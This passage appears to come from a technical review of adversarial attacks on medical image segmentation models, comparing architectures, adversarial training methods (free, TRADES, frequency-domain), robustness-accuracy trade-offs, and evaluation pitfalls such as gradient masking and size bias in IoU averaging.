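Pixel attacks barely transfer between models, except on Hecktor. On BTCV, SegResNet lost 60.73 points to PGD examples made on itself, but at most 4.73 to examples made on any other model. When the examples were made on UNet, the other five models ranked in the same order as on clean scans, with SegResNet first at 79.78. The reversal under PGD therefore matters mainly if the attacker has the model's weights. Malik and colleagues suggest that repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the source model, which would explain why single-step FGSM usually transfers better than PGD even though it damages the source model less.

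VAFA transfers well between models on the organ datasets. On BTCV, examples made on UNet, without access to the other models' weights, lowered SegResNet's score from 80.84 to 34.39 and UNETR's from 72.53 to 45.49. UNETR, the least accurate model on clean scans, therefore scored higher under attack than SegResNet, the most accurate. Hecktor is again the exception, with average losses below 10 points.

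Malik and colleagues traced most of VAFA's damage to the low frequencies, which carry the coarse structure of a scan. They propose that different models all rely on this structure, so removing it harms all of them. This fits the results on the organ datasets but does not explain why VAFA transfers so poorly on Hecktor. They also say that adversarial examples made on SwinUNETR transfer well because it combines convolution and attention. UNETR combines them too, yet on BTCV its VAFA examples lowered other models' scores by 39.5 points on average, less than the 43.4 points for examples made on the purely convolutional UNet.

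They applied the same examples to SAM-Med3D, a foundation model, meaning one trained on a large, varied dataset for use on many tasks. It was far more resistant than the other models on the abdominal datasets. On VAFA examples made on UNet, it scored 66.26 on BTCV, compared with 45.49 for the best of the five other targets, and 69.82 on AbdomenCT-1k, compared with 38.75.

They credit large-scale training for this resistance, but the results on the other two datasets complicate that conclusion. Under the same attack, SAM-Med3D scored 47.01 on ACDC, below all five other targets, and 36.77 on Hecktor, where the others scored between 60 and 69. The study reports no clean Dice for SAM-Med3D, so we cannot tell how much the attack lowered these scores. The model may segment hearts and head and neck tumours poorly even on clean scans. The study also includes no attack that used SAM-Med3D's weights,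 so its scores are comparable only with the other models' transfer results. Large-scale training does not guarantee high clean accuracy either. In the *M3DA* (2025) benchmark, a fine-tuned SAM-Med3D beat UNETR on clean scans but not a standard U-Net trained from scratch.

### How much the architecture explains

The abstract of the six-model study ranks transformers as the most robust, followed by convolutional models, with Mamba models "the most vulnerable". The white-box averages do not support ranking Mamba models last. Across four attacks and four datasets, SegResNet, a convolutional model, lost the most, at 47.03 points, followed by UMamba-B (43.76), UNet (42.54), UMamba-E (42.35), SwinUNETR (36.49) and UNETR (34.15). The paper's discussion of these results calls the convolutional models the least robust.

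The claim about Mamba fits the transfer results better. On BTCV, VAFA examples made on other models lowered UMamba-E's score by an average of 55 points and UMamba-B's by 48, compared with 45 for SegResNet and 26 for UNETR. The two Mamba models also lost the most on AbdomenCT-1k, but UNet lost the most on ACDC.

UNETR loses the fewest points under attack partly because its clean scores are low. Subtracting each model's average loss from its average clean Dice puts SwinUNETR first at 41.8 and UNETR second at 39.0. SegResNet is still last at 34.5, only 0.2 points behind UMamba-E.

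With two models in each family, it is hard to separate the effect of the family from that of the particular network. On BTCV, the two convolutional models' losses under PGD differ by 17 points, whereas UNet's loss is within 5 points of both Mamba models' losses. The transformers' large advantage under PGD also appears only on the two abdominal CT datasets. On ACDC, the Mamba models keep slightly more of their accuracy. Malik and colleagues do not claim to explain theoretically why the models differ, and their results are best read as measurements of six networks.

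In contrast, Mamba models resisted attack better than transformers in some tests of photograph classifiers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) used FGSM with a budget of 8/255. The smallest VMamba, a Mamba classifier, kept 42.9% accuracy, compared with 28.9% for the smallest Swin transformer. Among the largest versions, Swin led by 54.8% to 51.2%, and under 20 steps of PGD nearly all models fell almost to zero. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) also found VMamba more robust to attack than transformers, though its results weakened as the models grew. Mamba's robustness seems to depend on the task, the model's size and the attack.

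### Comparisons where the two rankings agree

A more accurate model can also be more robust. Hanif and colleagues compared UNETR with a later design, UNETR++, on the BTCV scans. UNETR++ scored 84.7 on clean scans, compared with 74.3 for UNETR. It also scored higher under both PGD at 8/255 (67.1 to 50.8) and VAFA (39.3 to 29.8).

More recent evidence against a general reversal comes from *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 2D networks on thyroid ultrasound, lung nodule CT and liver tumour MRI. Excluding the paper's own model, seven networks have both clean and PGD scores. The correlations between the two rankings are +0.71 for thyroid images, +0.64 for lung nodules and +0.71 for liver tumours. The Mamba-based VM-UNet had the highest clean Dice of the seven on thyroid images and came second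 under PGD. It was not last under PGD on any dataset.

These correlations are no more conclusive than the negative ones, since with seven models a correlation would need to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. Lu and colleagues also describe their attack budget only as "standard" and label the lung results as thyroid results in one place. Still, the correlations are positive on all three datasets, so it is unsafe to assume that the most accurate model will be the most fragile. Part of the positive correlation comes from UNeXt, a lightweight network that ranked last under attack on every dataset and also last on clean liver scans, by more than 4 points. A weak model that ranks last on both measures raises the correlation without showing how the leading models compare.

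The six-model study also omits nnU-Net, which many developers would consider first. nnU-Net is a framework that builds on U-Net and automatically adapts the preprocessing, network and training settings to each dataset. *Deep Learning-Based Segmentation of Peritoneal Cancer Index Regions from CT Imaging* (2026) still describes it as the state of the art in medical image segmentation, and selected it and SwinUNETR as two widely adopted approaches. In the *M3DA* benchmark, nnU-Net averaged a clean Dice of 82.9, compared with 78.5 for SwinUNETR and 73.8 for UNETR. SwinUNETR led the other five models under PGD on abdominal CT, but the study did not test whether it would also outperform nnU-Net.

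## The Medical Segmentation Decathlon under attack: robustness bought with clean accuracy

The six-model study left out nnU-Net, but Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez had already attacked it in *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation* (2021) and compared it with their own network, ROG. On clean scans, ROG had a mean Dice of 0.69, compared with 0.75 for nnU-Net. Under attack, ROG did far better than nnU-Net. Much of the loss in clean accuracy may have come from ROG's design and not from the training that made it robust.

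The comparison covers the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public collection of ten tasks with 2,633 CT and MRI volumes. Each task involves segmenting a different organ or tumour in scans from 30 to 750 patients. For the attack tests, Daza and colleagues trained the models on 80% of the scans and attacked them on the other 20%.

### Moving AutoAttack from classification to 3D scans

AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein designed in 2020 for image classifiers. It needs no tuning, which matters because a badly tuned attack can make a weak model look robust.

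- AutoPGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, starting with large steps and shortening them when progress stalls. It raises the cross-entropy, a standard training loss.
- AutoPGD-DLR runs the same search with another loss, which divides the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. It needs at least three classes, so the project page, BCV-Uniandes' *Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, lists it only for tasks with more than two.
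- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the model's decision boundary.
- Square Attack is a query attack. It alters randomly placed squares and keeps the alterations that make the output worse.

Daza and colleagues adapted the attacks to 3D segmentation by computing their losses voxel by voxel and replacing the squares in Square Attack with cubes.

Because segmentations can fail partially, they also had to choose a threshold for success. They counted an attack on task i as successful when

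$$\text{Dice}(x+\delta)<\frac{\mu_i}{2}$$

where μᵢ is the mean clean Dice for that task. If the clean mean is 0.90, the attack must push the score below 0.45. If it is 0.40, the attack must push it below 0.20. A heart contour with a Dice of 0.46 could therefore count as having withstood the attack, although it would be useless to a clinician. The rule also sets a lower bar for models that are poor to begin with, so success rates are hard to compare between tasks. The Dice scores themselves are more informative. These are the averages over the Decathlon for a ROG trained only on clean images:

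| Attack | Mean Dice |
|---|---|
| None | 0.738 |
| FAB-T | 0.738 |
| Square Attack | 0.579 |
| AutoPGD-DLR | 0.358 |
| AutoPGD-CE | 0.122 |

FAB-T found no adversarial examples. Daza and colleagues suspect that its method, which treats the decision boundary as locally flat, is poorly suited to segmentation. The full benchmark takes the worst result of the four attacks for each scan, but because FAB-T fails and AutoPGD-CE is much stronger than the other attacks, it mostly measures resistance to AutoPGD-CE.

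They compared AutoPGD-CE with plain PGD by plotting the same model's Dice against attack budgets of up to 16/255 and measuring the area under each curve. The area was 0.48 for PGD and 0.30 for AutoPGD-CE. These values make sense only if the budget axis is rescaled to a length of 1, since the unscaled area could not exceed 16/255, or about 0.06. Each area is then the average Dice across the range of budgets, which plain PGD overstated by 0.18 compared with AutoPGD-CE.

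Step size may explain part of the difference. AutoPGD ran for only five steps. If plain PGD also took five steps, each of 2/255, it could change a voxel's value by at most 10/255, leaving much of the largest budget unused. Either way, the result supports the paper's claim that earlier tests probably underestimated how vulnerable medical models are.

### Adversarial training and its "free" version

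Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, usually PGD. The outer minimisation is the ordinary weight update, averaged over the training images. Developers alternate between the two because every change to the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. With 10 steps of PGD, each weight update needs ten extra forward and backward passes through the network, so training takes about 11 times as long. That can be impractical for 3D networks, which are already slow to train.

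Daza and colleagues used "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019. It relies on the fact that one backward pass can supply the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the image together:

1. Run the network forward and backward on a batch of scans with the current perturbation added.
2. Use the weight gradient to lower the loss.
3. Use the image gradient from the same pass to change the perturbation so that the loss rises, keeping it within the budget.
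4. Replay the same batch, then move to the next one after a fixed number of replays.

According to BCV-Uniandes' code page, *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation* first trained ROG on clean images and then fine-tuned it with free adversarial training, which gave two versions for each task. The fine-tuning used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and five replays. The attack needs no separate passes, so a weight update takes about as much computation as in ordinary training. However, the perturbation takes only one step between weight updates and is always slightly out of date.

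### The clean loss is concentrated in one task

ROG is a small network with 2.6 million parameters, arranged as a triangular lattice that processes the scan at four resolutions. The paper's results table lists the tasks only by number, but a figure gives their names. The scores below come from the Decathlon's test server.

| Task | nnU-Net | ROG | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Brain tumour | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
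| T2 Heart | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| T3 Liver | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| T4 Hippocampus | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| T5 Prostate | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| T6 Lung | 0.69 | 0.36 | **0.33** |
| T7 Pancreas | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| T8 Hepatic vessel | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| T9 Spleen | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| T10 Colon | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The lung tumour task accounts for 44% of the total gap between nnU-Net and ROG on clean scans. Without it, nnU-Net averages 0.77 and ROG 0.72. (With it, the ten nnU-Net scores average 0.76, compared with the 0.75 reported in the paper.) On clean scans, a hospital that chose ROG over nnU-Net would lose no accuracy in segmenting the pancreas but almost half its accuracy in segmenting lung tumours.

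Daza and colleagues do not explain the lung result. One possible cause is that they made all their design choices on the pancreas and prostate tasks, where ROG matches or nearly matches nnU-Net. Another is the clean-up step after segmentation, which deletes predicted tumours below a size threshold based on the average tumour in the dataset. If it deleted the only tumour in a scan, that scan would score 0.

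### Separating the architecture from the training

The 0.06 gap in mean Dice does not measure how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. The paper presents these results as a test "in a clean setup" and does not specify which version of ROG produced them. If it was the version trained on clean images, adversarial training did not contribute to the gap. The two systems also differ in that nnU-Net combines several models and ROG is a single network.

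Comparing the two versions of ROG better isolates the effect of training. Free adversarial training generally improved scores under attack, especially for large or well-defined structures such as the liver and the left atrium of the heart. In most tasks, Daza and colleagues saw no major loss on clean scans. ROG's robustness comes mainly from this training rather than from its lattice design, since AutoPGD-CE reduced the clean-trained version's score from 0.738 to 0.122.

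Daza and colleagues did not compare ROG with an adversarially trained nnU-Net. They ruled out existing methods for adversarial training partly because some train several models per task, which would multiply the computation required. Their results show that a developer should consider adversarial training, but not that ROG is the best network to apply it to.

In *Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) measured the loss of clean accuracy by training one network design with and without adversarial training. They used 305 abdominal CT scans with labelled pancreases and limited perturbations to 3% of the intensity range, or about 10 Hounsfield units. I-FGSM, the stronger of their two attacks, repeats FGSM in small steps much as PGD does.

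| Training | Clean Dice | Dice under FGSM | Dice under I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.878 | 0.427 | 0.020 |
| Adversarial | 0.791 | 0.676 | 0.660 |

The network lost 0.09 on clean scans and gained 0.64 under I-FGSM. The standard deviation across clean scans also rose from 0.07 to 0.12. The 0.64 figure probably overestimates the gain, because the test attack had the same budget, step size and number of steps as the training attack.

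The loss of clean accuracy may also be larger than necessary. Li and colleagues replaced every training image with its adversarial version, so the network never trained on unaltered scans. ROG trained on clean images first, which may be one reason it lost less accuracy.

### The case that the trade-off is inherent

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In their example, each input has one strong feature, which points to the correct class 95% of the time, and many weak features, each barely related to the class. Averaging enough weak features gives more than 99% accuracy. The attacker can shift every feature slightly, making the weak ones resemble those of the other class without flipping the strong one.

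Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on clean inputs. In 5% of these inputs, the strong feature is wrong and contradicts the weak ones. With a total error of 1%, the classifier can misjudge at most a fifth of these contradictory inputs, so it must usually side with the weak features. When the attacker alters an input whose strong feature is right, the result is the same contradictory pattern, except that the weak features are now the misleading ones. The classifier gets at most a fifth of these right, which limits its accuracy under attack to 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%. In general, if p is the reliability of the strong feature and η is the classifier's clean error, then

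$$\text{accuracy under attack}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\eta$$

At 96% clean accuracy, the limit rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures. More data does not help, because the conflict lies in the data distribution.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

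$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error R_nat is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error R_bdy is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change could push across its decision boundary. The two conflict completely in an example where the inputs are points on a line, divided into stripes as wide as the attack budget, with neighbouring stripes in opposite classes. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

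Their training method, TRADES, lets the developer decide how much weight to give each part. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* writes its loss as

$$L_{\text{TRADES}}=\text{CE}\big(y,f(x)\big)+\beta\,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta^{*})\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the correct label and the prediction f(x) on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction shifts when the attacker adds the worst perturbation found, δ*. A larger β favours stable predictions over accurate ones. The work on biomedical images set β to 5. On photographs, Zhang and colleagues reached about 57% accuracy under white-box attack, while earlier defences tested in the same setting reached at most about 47%.

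Both examples concern classifiers, and neither proves that segmentation of medical scans involves the same conflict. Whether it does depends on how much a model's accuracy relies on patterns that an attacker can erase within the limit on changes to the scan. A segmentation model might lose its fragile cues in a few places, such as a faint tumour edge, and stay accurate elsewhere. That would fit the observation that ROG gained most on large, well-defined structures.

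### The case that data and training can shrink it

With few training images, adversarial training can even improve clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly on handwritten digits, where the adversarial examples worked like extra training data. As they added real data, the benefit faded, and eventually adversarial training reduced clean accuracy. Some Decathlon tasks have only a few dozen patients, so a small drop in clean accuracy on those tasks does not guarantee a small drop with a much larger dataset.

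Additional unlabelled data may ease the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In robust self-training, developers train an ordinary model, use it to label new images, and then train a robust model on both sets. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that this removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. The proof is consistent with the result of Tsipras and colleagues, who built their example so that no classifier could be both accurate and robust. The approach is attractive for hospitals, which have many more scans than expert contours. The second term of TRADES needs no labels, so it can use unlabelled scans directly.

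Hanif and colleagues tried to reduce the drop in clean accuracy by changing the attack used in training. Their frequency-domain adversarial training makes its adversarial examples with VAFA, the compression attack. The training loss is the sum of the Dice losses on the clean and attacked scans and a penalty for differences in frequency content between the two outputs. The table compares this method with ordinary training and PGD training on the BTCV abdominal scans. PGD had a budget of 4/255, and the averages include the background.

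| Network | Training | Clean Dice | Dice under PGD | Dice under VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNETR | Ordinary | 0.743 | 0.627 | 0.322 |
| UNETR | PGD | 0.735 | 0.655 | 0.425 |
| UNETR | Frequency-domain | 0.757 | 0.659 | 0.663 |
| UNETR++ | Ordinary | 0.847 | 0.775 | 0.453 |
| UNETR++ | PGD | 0.754 | 0.678 | 0.382 |
| UNETR++ | Frequency-domain | 0.827 | 0.706 | 0.782 |

For UNETR, frequency-domain training improved all three scores, though the clean gain of 0.014 is well within the uncertainty for 12 test scans. For UNETR++, it lowered the clean score by 0.02 and greatly improved resistance to VAFA, but left the network less resistant to PGD than ordinary training did. PGD training was worse still, lowering the clean score by 0.09 and the score under PGD by 0.10. Hanif and colleagues took the ordinary models from their original developers but ran the adversarial training themselves with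 default settings, so unsuitable settings may explain the poor results. A developer should therefore compare an adversarially trained model with the original under the same attack, and not assume that a loss of clean accuracy comes with a gain in robustness.

The wavelet method that Lu and colleagues published in November 2025 aims to improve robustness without adversarial training. During training, it adds small random noise to the network's internal features. It also splits the image into four frequency bands, keeps the coarse one, reweights the bands for horizontal and vertical detail, and discards the band for diagonal detail, which is the most sensitive to noise. The network then processes the rebuilt image together with the original.

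| Dataset | U-Net, clean | U-Net, PGD | Wavelet method, clean | Wavelet method, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid ultrasound | 0.830 | 0.376 | 0.891 | 0.654 |
| Lung nodule CT | 0.867 | 0.376 | 0.873 | 0.695 |
| Liver tumour MRI | 0.764 | 0.218 | 0.782 | 0.488 |

The method beat U-Net in both clean accuracy and robustness on all three datasets. On thyroid images, Lu and colleagues added its parts one at a time to a baseline that scored 0.861 on clean images and 0.406 under PGD. A module that combines features at several scales raised these scores to 0.885 and 0.502. Adding the training noise then raised the score under attack to 0.628 and lowered the clean score by only 0.003, and adding the wavelet step raised the two scores to 0.891 and 0.654. On lung nodules, however, stronger training noise still improved robustness at the expense of clean accuracy, so they chose a noise level that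 balanced the two.

Adversarial training was still more effective than the wavelet method alone. It raised a plain U-Net's score under PGD on lung nodules to 0.763, and the two methods together reached 0.871. Lu and colleagues say the combination does not sacrifice clean accuracy, but they give no clean score for it. The combined score under attack is only 0.002 below the clean score of the same network without adversarial training, which is unusually good and needs confirmation with a stronger attack and a stated budget. The lung scores are also not comparable with those from the Decathlon, because the images were crops centred on a nodule, so the network did not have to find it.

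Research from 2026 suggests that better training reduces the loss of clean accuracy but does not eliminate it. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still reports that robustness often comes with lower clean accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) measured this loss for two models that identify where a photograph was taken. When clean accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 5 percentage points, its method achieved 47% and 55% accuracy under attack, while no version from plain adversarial training stayed within the limit. Plain training eventually reached higher robustness, 56% and 58%, but only after losing more than 13 points of clean accuracy.

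Showing the model more clean images during training is a simpler adjustment, but its effects are less predictable. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), doubling the weight on clean examples raised the clean accuracy of two photograph classifiers by 0.7 and 0.4 points. Under attack at 8/255, accuracy rose by 1.4 points for the smaller network and fell by 1.6 for the larger one.

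The closest medical result from 2026 is in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, which adversarially trained a network that stands in for human readers when hospitals choose CT settings. The network became more robust, with no statistically significant change in its ability to detect and locate targets. This may not carry over to segmentation, because the task was to judge image quality, and a network can locate a lesion correctly while drawing its edge badly.

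## When stronger attacks overturn a robustness score

The robustness scores of medical models come from a few attacks, often run for a few steps. A stronger attack can lower these scores, and may lower one model's much more than another's. Halmosi and colleagues used stronger attacks to re-test 22 adversarially trained models that segment everyday photographs. Under these attacks, several models that earlier papers had presented as robust labelled almost no pixels correctly.

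### Ten attacks on 22 models

The photographs came from two public datasets, PASCAL VOC (common objects such as birds) and Cityscapes (street scenes). Six of the ten attacks maximize damage while keeping changes to the image within a limit of 8/255. The other four search for a small change that does a set amount of damage, and Halmosi and colleagues clipped those changes to the same limit. They ran every attack on every image and kept the most damaging result.

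The table shows pixel accuracy, the percentage of pixels labelled correctly, for one network design (PSPNet) on PASCAL VOC. DDC and SegPGD are attacks designed for segmentation, used here to make the training examples.

| Attack used in training | Adversarial share of each batch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.85 | 0.00 |
| DDC | 50% | 91.42 | 0.00 |
| PGD | 50% | 91.23 | 0.51 |
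| SegPGD | 50% | 88.19 | 0.19 |
| PGD | 100% | 79.26 | 39.25 |
| SegPGD | 100% | 79.12 | 46.15 |

Training on half clean and half adversarial images gave almost no protection. The DDC and SegPGD models resisted changes of up to about 0.5/255, compared with 0.25/255 for an ordinary model. Both amounts are smaller than one step on a 256-level scale.

Training only on adversarial images preserved some robustness, but it reduced accuracy more than the scores in the table show. Background makes up 74% of the pixels, so a model that labelled everything as background would score about 74%, only 5 points below the clean score of the fully PGD-trained model. On object pixels alone, the PGD-trained model scored 40.59% on clean images and 8.15% under attack. Training only on adversarial images worked better on street scenes, where the fully SegPGD-trained model scored 83.32% on clean images and 69.84%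 under attack.

Any single attack would have overstated the robustness of the half-trained PGD model on PASCAL VOC. Individually, the ten attacks left accuracies ranging from 2.75% to 72.60%, and taking the worst result for each image lowered the score to 0.51%.

### Why the half-trained models had looked robust

Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) had already traced much of the problem to the choice of attack in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*. The table gives mean IoU (%) on Cityscapes, with the number of steps in brackets. The last column uses each image's worst result across all their attacks.

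| Training | Clean | PGD (6) | PGD (120) | CIRA+ (120) | Worst of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC, 50% adversarial | 71.70 | 28.70 | 14.28 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| PGD, 50% adversarial | 69.00 | 25.80 | 14.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PGD, 100% adversarial | 42.47 | 19.01 | 11.32 | 13.79 | 10.13 |

After six steps of PGD, the half-trained models appear more robust. Running 120 steps cuts their scores by about half, but they still lead. The order reverses only under attacks on the network's internal features. One such attack, CIRA, pushes the features towards a random direction. After 120 steps of CIRA, the fully trained model scores 35.09, compared with 14.38 for the half-trained PGD model and 10.89 for the DDC model. CIRA+, which also increases the usual loss, reduces both half-trained models' scores to below 1.

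Halmosi and Jelasity attribute the misleading scores to gradient masking, which they call gradient obfuscation. The gradient an attacker computes is then a poor guide to which changes would do harm, so the attack fails even though harmful changes exist. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes an extreme case in ballot classifiers. Some networks were so confident that numerical rounding made the gradient zero, which gave FGSM and PGD no direction to follow.

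One symptom of gradient masking is that a model resists white-box attacks but fails under black-box ones. White-box attackers know more about the model, so their attacks should work at least as well. *Keep It Real* (2025) found this symptom in a defence that compresses images before classifying them. The defence withstood attacks that used its gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks.

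Masking is a plausible explanation for the half-trained segmentation models, but Halmosi and Jelasity did not prove it. They point out that the fully trained model did worse against PGD, the attack it had trained on, than the model that had seen half as many adversarial images. It is also unclear how much of the failure comes from the half-and-half mix. When Croce and colleagues trained a different network with a weak two-step attack for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was also 0%. When they trained with five-step attacks, it was 65.3%.

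Differences in scoring also helped hide the weakness. The original evaluations of the DDC and SegPGD models divided each image into overlapping tiles and averaged the predictions where tiles overlapped, which raises the score. For clean images only, they also averaged in the prediction for a mirrored copy of the image.

### The Segmentation Ensemble Attack

Croce and colleagues built the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) to make such tests more reliable. It starts from the weakness that CosPGD also addresses, which is that pixels the model already gets wrong dominate the usual cross-entropy loss. Let p be the probability a model gives to a pixel's correct class. The pixel's pull on the score of that class is

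$$\text{cross-entropy: } 1-p\qquad\qquad \text{Jensen–Shannon: } \tfrac12\,p(1-p)\ln\frac{1+p}{p}$$

Under cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit has magnitude 0.10 for a pixel where the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 for an already mislabeled pixel where that probability is 0.01. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between the prediction and the correct label, these magnitudes become 0.034 and 0.023, so the attack gives relatively more weight to pixels the model still labels correctly.

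SEA runs three attacks, each with its own loss:

1. The first uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
2. The second uses cross-entropy but ignores every pixel that is already wrong. Ignored pixels can flip back to the correct label, which is a drawback of this loss.
3. The third does the same and divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

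Each attack runs AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, for 300 steps. The first 90 steps use twice the budget, the next 90 use one and a half times the budget, and the last 120 use the budget itself, because searches confined to the final budget sometimes got stuck. SEA then keeps the worst result. The table shows the pixel accuracy of one adversarially trained model on PASCAL VOC.

| Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
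|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| 8/255 | 77.8 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| 12/255 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 |

SEA uses three times as many steps in total as CosPGD or SegPGD, but that explains little of the difference at 12/255. SEA's second attack alone, with the same 300 steps as each of them, lowered accuracy to 31.5%. Increasing the steps per attack from 50 to 300 made SEA substantially stronger, but increasing them to 500 lowered the scores by only about another 0.1 points.

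All three of SEA's attacks rely on gradients, so SEA can overestimate the robustness of a model that masks them. Croce and colleagues say that SEA needs a strong black-box attack alongside it. Newer losses may also improve on SEA. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by $p^{1-q}$, where p is the model's predicted probability for the pixel's correct class. This concentrates the attack on pixels where p is near (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.75 for q = −2 and 0.5 for q = 0. The best fixed q depended on the dataset, the network and the budget, so the method raises q during the attack. It had the best average rank in a comparison that included two of SEA's losses run separately.

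### Small objects fail first

At 8/255, the model in the table above has nearly the same pixel accuracy under SEA (71.7%) and the ten-attack test (71.84%). Halmosi and colleagues still concluded that the model is vulnerable, because they also averaged IoU differently.

The usual mean IoU adds up the correct and incorrect pixels for each class across all images before dividing. Suppose a model perfectly outlines a bird of 9,000 pixels in one image and misses a bird of 100 pixels in another. The IoU for birds is then 9,000/9,100 = 0.99. Computing the IoU for each image and then averaging gives 0.50.

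On clean images, the two methods gave the model nearly equal scores, 72.09% pooled and 74.07% per image. Under attack they diverged, as the comparison with the fully SegPGD-trained PSPNet shows:

| Model under attack | Pixel accuracy | Pooled mean IoU | Per-image mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from Croce and colleagues | 71.84 | 32.79 | 13.20 |
| PSPNet, 100% SegPGD training | 46.15 | 5.88 | 13.31 |

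The first model does more than five times as well as the second on the pooled score, but the two are level on the per-image score. Halmosi and colleagues call this a size bias and suggest that the first model learned to protect large objects at the expense of small ones. In their example images, the attacks erased small birds completely but left more of a large one.

They inferred the bias from the gap between the two averages and from looking at predictions, without grouping scores by object size. Size may not explain the whole gap, because a few stray pixels of a class absent from an image give that class an IoU of 0 for the image but barely change the pooled score.

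Small lesions may be similarly exposed. This is an inference from photographs, but it fits what Daza and colleagues saw on medical scans, where adversarial training helped most with large or well-defined structures. Dietrich and McShannon note that attacks on segmentation can remove a detected region entirely. Averaging Dice over scans keeps patients separate, but each scan's score still pools its lesions. If a model finds a tumour of 10,000 voxels and misses five metastases of 100 voxels each, its Dice score is 0.98.

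Reporting results by lesion size would expose such failures. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) did this for unattacked images. It divided the lesions into three equal groups by size, with lesions of 135 to 270 pixels in the smallest group, and gave the mean Dice for each group. Doing the same for attacked images would need no new annotations.

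### Visible distortion is a poor guide to attack strength

How much an attack alters an image may be a poor guide to the attack's strength. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between the two in seven classifiers tested on four medical datasets. The correlation between attack success and structural similarity to the original image was −0.11. They ran 3,500 combinations of dataset, attack, budget, source model and target model, including 2,520 transfer attacks, in which the source and target were different models. When they raised the budget from 2/255 to 32/255, the success rate of transfer attacks on convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%.

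Curl and colleagues counted any mislabelled image as a success, but their networks had been trained only on everyday photographs and probably mislabelled many medical images before any attack. This may explain why the success rate was similarly high at every budget. The ten attacks on PASCAL VOC are better evidence because they did very different amounts of damage within one budget.

### What a usable score requires

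A robustness score is a sound basis for choosing a model only if the testers used several kinds of attack, ran them for enough steps and adapted them to each model. They should also report the worst result for each image and break the results down by object size. The two broadest medical comparisons meet some of these conditions.

| Condition | Malik and colleagues, six models | Daza and colleagues, Decathlon |
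|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of attack | Yes, four | Yes, four, including a query attack |
| Enough steps | Doubtful, 20 for PGD | Doubtful, 5 for AutoPGD |
| Attacks adapted to each model | Partly, computed on each model's weights | Partly, computed on each model's weights |
| Worst result for each scan | No, separate averages for each attack | Yes |
| Results by lesion size | No | No, by task only |

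The number of attack steps needed depends on the purpose. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which tested 76 segmentation models for photographs, argues that 20 steps are enough to compare models. The Cityscapes results partly support this, since PGD ranked the half-trained models higher at both 6 and 120 steps. Only a different kind of attack corrected the ranking, so a developer with limited computing time may gain more from adding another kind of attack than from running more steps. Nearly all the models in the same benchmark failed at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and could not be compared at that level, a problem that testing at several budgets avoids.

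Neither medical comparison shows the main symptom of gradient masking. The query attack did much less damage to the clean-trained ROG than the best gradient attack did. On the abdominal scans in the six-model study, PGD examples made on other models did far less damage than those made on the attacked model itself. SwinUNETR's lead under PGD is therefore unlikely to result from gradient masking, although longer attacks could still narrow it.

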